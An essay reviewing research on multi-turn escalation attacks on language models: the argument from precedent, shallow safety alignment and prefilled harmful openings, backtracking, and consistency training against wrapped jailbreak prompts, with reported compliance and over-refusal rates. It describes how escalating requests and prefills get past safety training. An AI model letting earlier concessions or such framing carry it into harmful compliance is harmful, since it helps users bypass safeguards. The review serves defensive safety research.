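A model's earlier yes justifies a later one only if the first was right and the same reason applies to the new request. Developers have trained models to abandon a harmful reply partway through, and to answer a request the same way whatever text surrounds it. Both kinds of training have worked well in some tests, but most of those tests used single requests, not a larger request made after the model had granted a smaller one.

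### The argument from precedent

A user who has obtained one answer can use it to argue for the next:

1. The model granted request A.
2. Request B is like A in the relevant respects.
3. A model should treat like cases alike.
4. So the model should grant B.

The three premises show only that A and B deserve the same treatment. To reach the conclusion, the user also has to show that granting A was right. If B is plainly harmful and really is like A, the model should refuse B and should have refused A.

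Suppose a student is writing an essay for a competition that allows help with errors but requires entrants to write their own sentences. The student asks a model to correct the spelling and then the grammar, to reword a sentence and then a whole paragraph, and finally to write the conclusion from notes. Correcting the spelling was right because the sentences remained the student's own. That reason also covers the grammar but not the conclusion, so the model can refuse to write the conclusion without being inconsistent. Courts similarly decline to follow a precedent when the facts of the new case differ in a way that matters.

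The first answer may also have been a mistake. If the student mentions halfway through that the competition forbids all outside help, the model shouldn't correct the grammar just because it has already corrected the spelling. Courts sometimes follow a doubtful precedent because people have made plans that depend on it, and an earlier reply can occasionally matter for the same reason. If a model has formatted ten references in one style, it should format the eleventh the same way. But a user's plans can't justify further help with something harmful.

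A series of gradually larger requests is harder to resist because each one resembles the last. If a model always agrees to write up to ten percentage points more of the essay than it already has, it could write the whole essay in ten requests. A model that compares each request with the competition's rule will stop before then, though people could reasonably disagree about where.

Requests can also add up. A student's essay is still their own after a model suggests one better phrase, but it may not be after two hundred. The last request could therefore deserve a different answer from the first, even if both are for the same kind of help.

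The argument does have force when A was right and the new request really is like it. If the student returns with a second essay for the same competition and asks for the same spelling check, refusing would be arbitrary. But the reason to help is the same as for the first essay, and it would apply equally if the model had never seen that essay. The earlier answer shows that refusing would be inconsistent, without being a further reason to help.

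This suggests a standard for training. Apart from cases like the matching references, a model should respond to B as it would if the user had asked for it directly and supplied the same relevant facts. Those facts may include something the user revealed earlier, such as a legitimate purpose or a plan to hurt someone, but not the mere fact that the model said yes earlier.

### Recovering after a harmful start

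Researchers have studied recovery more closely within a single reply, where a harmful opening is comparable to the earlier concession. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training at the time mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. They compared the token probabilities of safety-trained Llama-2 and Gemma models on harmful answers with those of the base models. The difference was large at the start of the answer and much smaller later on.

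The formula for a reply's probability shows why such shallow training can look successful. If x is a harmful request and h₁, h₂, … are the tokens of a harmful answer, then

p(h₁, h₂, … | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor. But once the first token is in place, only the second factor matters, and training may have left it almost unchanged. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write training examples in which a refusal starts halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that always opens with a refusal produces no harmful continuations to penalise.

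Researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 recovery examples, in which a harmful answer of up to 100 tokens breaks off and a refusal follows. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. Given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases and the retrained one in 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. Retraining reduced general helpfulness slightly, as the model's share of wins against a fixed reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

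The model is now old, and 40 tokens is only a sentence or two. A real concession may run to hundreds of tokens, and the user's next message separates it from the new reply, which might help. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the marker that normally opens an assistant turn is inserted in the middle of a reply, the model's internal assessment of harm becomes much easier to detect, and that this effect grows as the harmful text gets longer. Every new reply in a chat begins with such a marker, so a model may find it easier to recover between replies than within one. The marker doesn't guarantee recovery, since Salmani and Lewis found that replies became less safe over long conversations.

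*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, can be improved by doing it in stages. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses the text of unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, this measure averaged 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after the staged version.

Another approach lets the model withdraw what it has written. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught two small models to produce a special reset token when a reply became unsafe and then start again. The user receives only the text after the token. On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 5.2% of the time after ordinary safety training and 1.5% after training with resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 10.8% and 6.1%. Scores on a general chat benchmark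 rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma.

Llama reset on about half of the harmful prompts, although the ordinary model gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were false alarms. On harmful prompts, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second and reduced the rate of useful output by roughly 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. A reset could protect later replies if the software left the deleted text out of the stored conversation. It can't undo a concession the model made in an earlier turn, because it acts only on the reply in progress.

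*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) refines the method by having the model name the type of violation and go back a set distance instead of rewriting the whole reply. It also reports that a model trained on data from an earlier backtracking method gave significantly worse answers on a chat benchmark than a standard model, so teaching a model to backtrack can make its answers worse if the training data are poor.

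Reasoning models could in principle notice a bad start while thinking. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that they identify bad reasoning accurately when asked about it, but struggle to recover when experimenters insert the same reasoning into their own. In tests with harmful insertions, the smallest model in each of three families resisted best, so greater capability doesn't seem to solve the problem.

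Training on bad reasoning may do more than training on recovery examples. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes training in which the model's reasoning was started for it, with unsafe thoughts on harmful requests and a refusal on harmless ones. The model had to abandon that opening to earn a high reward. Safety also improved on requests without a supplied opening. This training is closer to the standard for precedent than recovery examples are, because it also treats a mistaken refusal as an error.

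A similar experiment in mathematics is less conclusive. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) found that training on flawed solutions helped a model handle misleading starts without reducing its normal accuracy. But its error bars overlapped with those of a model trained without the flawed solutions, so ordinary training may account for much of the gain.

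### Answering alike with and without added context

Consistency training targets the standard more directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each clean prompt with a wrapped version, which placed the same request inside text likely to change the answer, such as a fictional setting. They recorded the model's reply to the clean prompt and trained the model to give the same reply to the wrapped one. For harmful requests, they used only cases in which the model had refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one.

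On one set of wrapped harmful requests, this training reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. A second method, which matched the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its replies, blocked fewer harmful requests but let the model answer more harmless ones. Models trained on replies complied with 5.7% of harmful requests, averaged over two sets, and answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. For models trained on activations, the corresponding rates were 38.1% and 88.3%.

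Those harmless requests were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues also left out the examples that developers normally add to prevent needless refusals, and they expect that including them would make such refusals less common. They warn that the method assumes the model already behaves well on the clean prompt, so a model that grants a harmful request when asked directly could learn to grant it consistently.

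This consistency across prompts means that the answer to B is the same whether or not A came first. In a foot-in-the-door conversation, it conflicts with consistency with past replies, which makes a yes to B more likely after a yes to A. In the essay example, a model that stays consistent with its past replies might write the conclusion because it had reworded a paragraph, while a model that is consistent across prompts would respond as if the student had opened with the request for a conclusion.

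Different conversations can call for different kinds of consistency. If a user asks a model to shorten its second suggestion, the request makes no sense without the earlier reply, so there is no usable version with the earlier conversation removed to train on. Irpan and colleagues wrapped single prompts in added text, and extending their method to escalating conversations would require requests that make sense on their own.

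In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested four training methods. One trains the model on replies, and the other three match internal activity at different points in the model. In one test, they supplied the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request. The table shows how many percentage points this opening added to the compliance rate.

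| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 36 |
| Matching activations | 50 | 80 |
| Matching attention patterns | 46 | 36 |
| Matching replies | 0 | 0 |

The third internal method worked only when combined with training on replies. With 50 test prompts, a remaining effect of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed, but the difference between the methods is clear.

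A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal activity on the user's request can't depend on a supplied opening that comes afterwards. This activity is the same with and without the opening, so there is no difference for internal matching to train away. An earlier reply comes before the new request and can change how the model processes it, so internal matching might work better against a concession from an earlier turn than against a supplied opening.

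The experiment closest to a real conversation gives little support to that hope. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject every answer for 20 turns, and Gemma-3-27B's replies became increasingly distressed. By the last turn, 62.4% of its replies to ordinary prompts were highly distressed. Training on calm replies reduced this to 0%, while the internal methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. The clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the conversation had no counterpart for these methods to match. An escalating conversation would pose the same problem, although a self-contained final request would give them some text to compare.

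The same paper leaves it unclear whether this training also made the model safer. According to the main text, the training raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%, but an appendix gives the same two figures as refusal rates.

Gautam and colleagues also did not reproduce the large gains on wrapped requests. Across five models, average compliance with one set of harmful requests was 35% before training on replies and 36% after. Irpan and colleagues had reported significant improvements on two of the same models. The studies used different training data and settings, so the method's results may depend heavily on how developers apply it.

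A result from Gautam and colleagues bears on the idea that a concession suggests what kind of assistant is speaking. They gave a Gemma model short biographical facts about well-known people. With 32 facts, it took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time. After training on replies with facts about one such figure, it never took on the identity of any of the 44 people they tested, including the harmless ones, whose identities it had previously adopted 97% of the time. That would be a loss for a user who wanted to practise an interview with a historical scientist.

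General abilities declined less. After training against supplied openings, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 59.4% to 58.6%. Training against distressed replies lowered Gemma's rating on a chat benchmark from 9.48 to 9.10 out of 10.

### Changing the record instead of the model

The software around a model can also remove or reword earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, models that received only the latest exchange often answered about as well as those that received the full conversation. Replacing all earlier replies with a placeholder reduced quality modestly, and deleting the whole history reduced it substantially. Keeping the latest exchange or one-sentence summaries used roughly an eighth of the text, which gives developers another reason to shorten the history.

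For safety, which of these edits is used matters more than their average effect on quality. Keeping only the latest exchange would remove a concession from ten turns ago but preserve the most recent one, which an escalating user builds on. A summary that mentions the assistant's help would also keep a concession in the context. Whether either edit lowers harmful compliance is unknown.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* also describes a classifier that predicts when a model should receive its earlier replies. Li and colleagues also recommend managing the history selectively, because most of the replacements they tried made no difference. In tasks with a right or wrong answer, 48.4% of the failed conversations they examined could be turned into successes by replacing a single reply. But they found these replies by trying each replacement and checking the result. A deployed system would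 have to pick the right reply in advance, and they have proposed such a system but not built it.

Relabelling an earlier answer changes its stated author but not its words. In the experiment on latitudes, crediting an answer to another model removed its influence, but nobody has tried this with a concession to a harmful request. Relabelling would also make the record false, so a user who refers to "your last answer" might confuse the model. Newer models also sometimes disregard claims about authorship.

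Memory notes are a more natural place to limit precedent, since a note can record which task a permission covered and when it expires. But narrower wording helped little in *The Memory Trap*, so the software could instead withhold a note from unrelated tasks, or require fresh confirmation for risky actions even if a note permits them. The effect of these proposals on escalation has not been measured.

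Editing the conversation history may fail to change a behaviour even when the history causes it. Gautam and colleagues mention, with few details, that rewriting the history did not reduce distressed replies under repeated rejection. The user's rejections in that experiment were themselves a source of pressure, and editing the assistant's replies would not remove them. Nor would it remove a user's repeated requests for something harmful.

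### Keeping the protection of earlier refusals

A measure that weakened every effect of earlier replies would also weaken refusals, which can persist through a conversation. Qi and colleagues showed that even a few words of refusal can strongly constrain what follows. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B produced harmful output for 68.6% of harmful requests. When they made its replies begin with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had learned from ordinary text that people seldom refuse a request and then fulfil it.

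The invented example with permissive and strict assistants shows what a conversation could lose. A direct request for something harmful succeeds 9.8% of the time. Suppose a user makes five such requests in a row. If the model answered each as though it were the first, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.902⁵, or about 40%. If each refusal counts as evidence that the assistant is strict, the chance is

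1 − (0.1 × 0.2⁵ + 0.9 × 0.98⁵),

or about 19%. Ignoring its own refusals would make the model more than twice as likely to give in at some point.

In this example, the small request only sorts conversations and leaves average compliance unchanged, so even complete consistency across prompts would not reduce average compliance after a small request. To reduce it, developers would also have to make the direct request less likely to succeed.

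The training methods avoid part of this problem by working mostly in one direction. Recovery examples go from harmful text to a refusal, never the reverse. Zhang and colleagues trained their models not to abandon a safe start for an unsafe one, and Irpan and colleagues selected harmful requests that the model already refused when asked directly. Software could do the same with the record by keeping refusals and removing concessions.

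But refusals can be mistaken too, and a rule that always preserves them would make those mistakes permanent. If a model refuses to correct the student's spelling because it wrongly assumes that the competition forbids help, it should change its answer when the student shows it the rules. This is easier if the model gave its reason when it refused, because it can then check whether that reason still applies.
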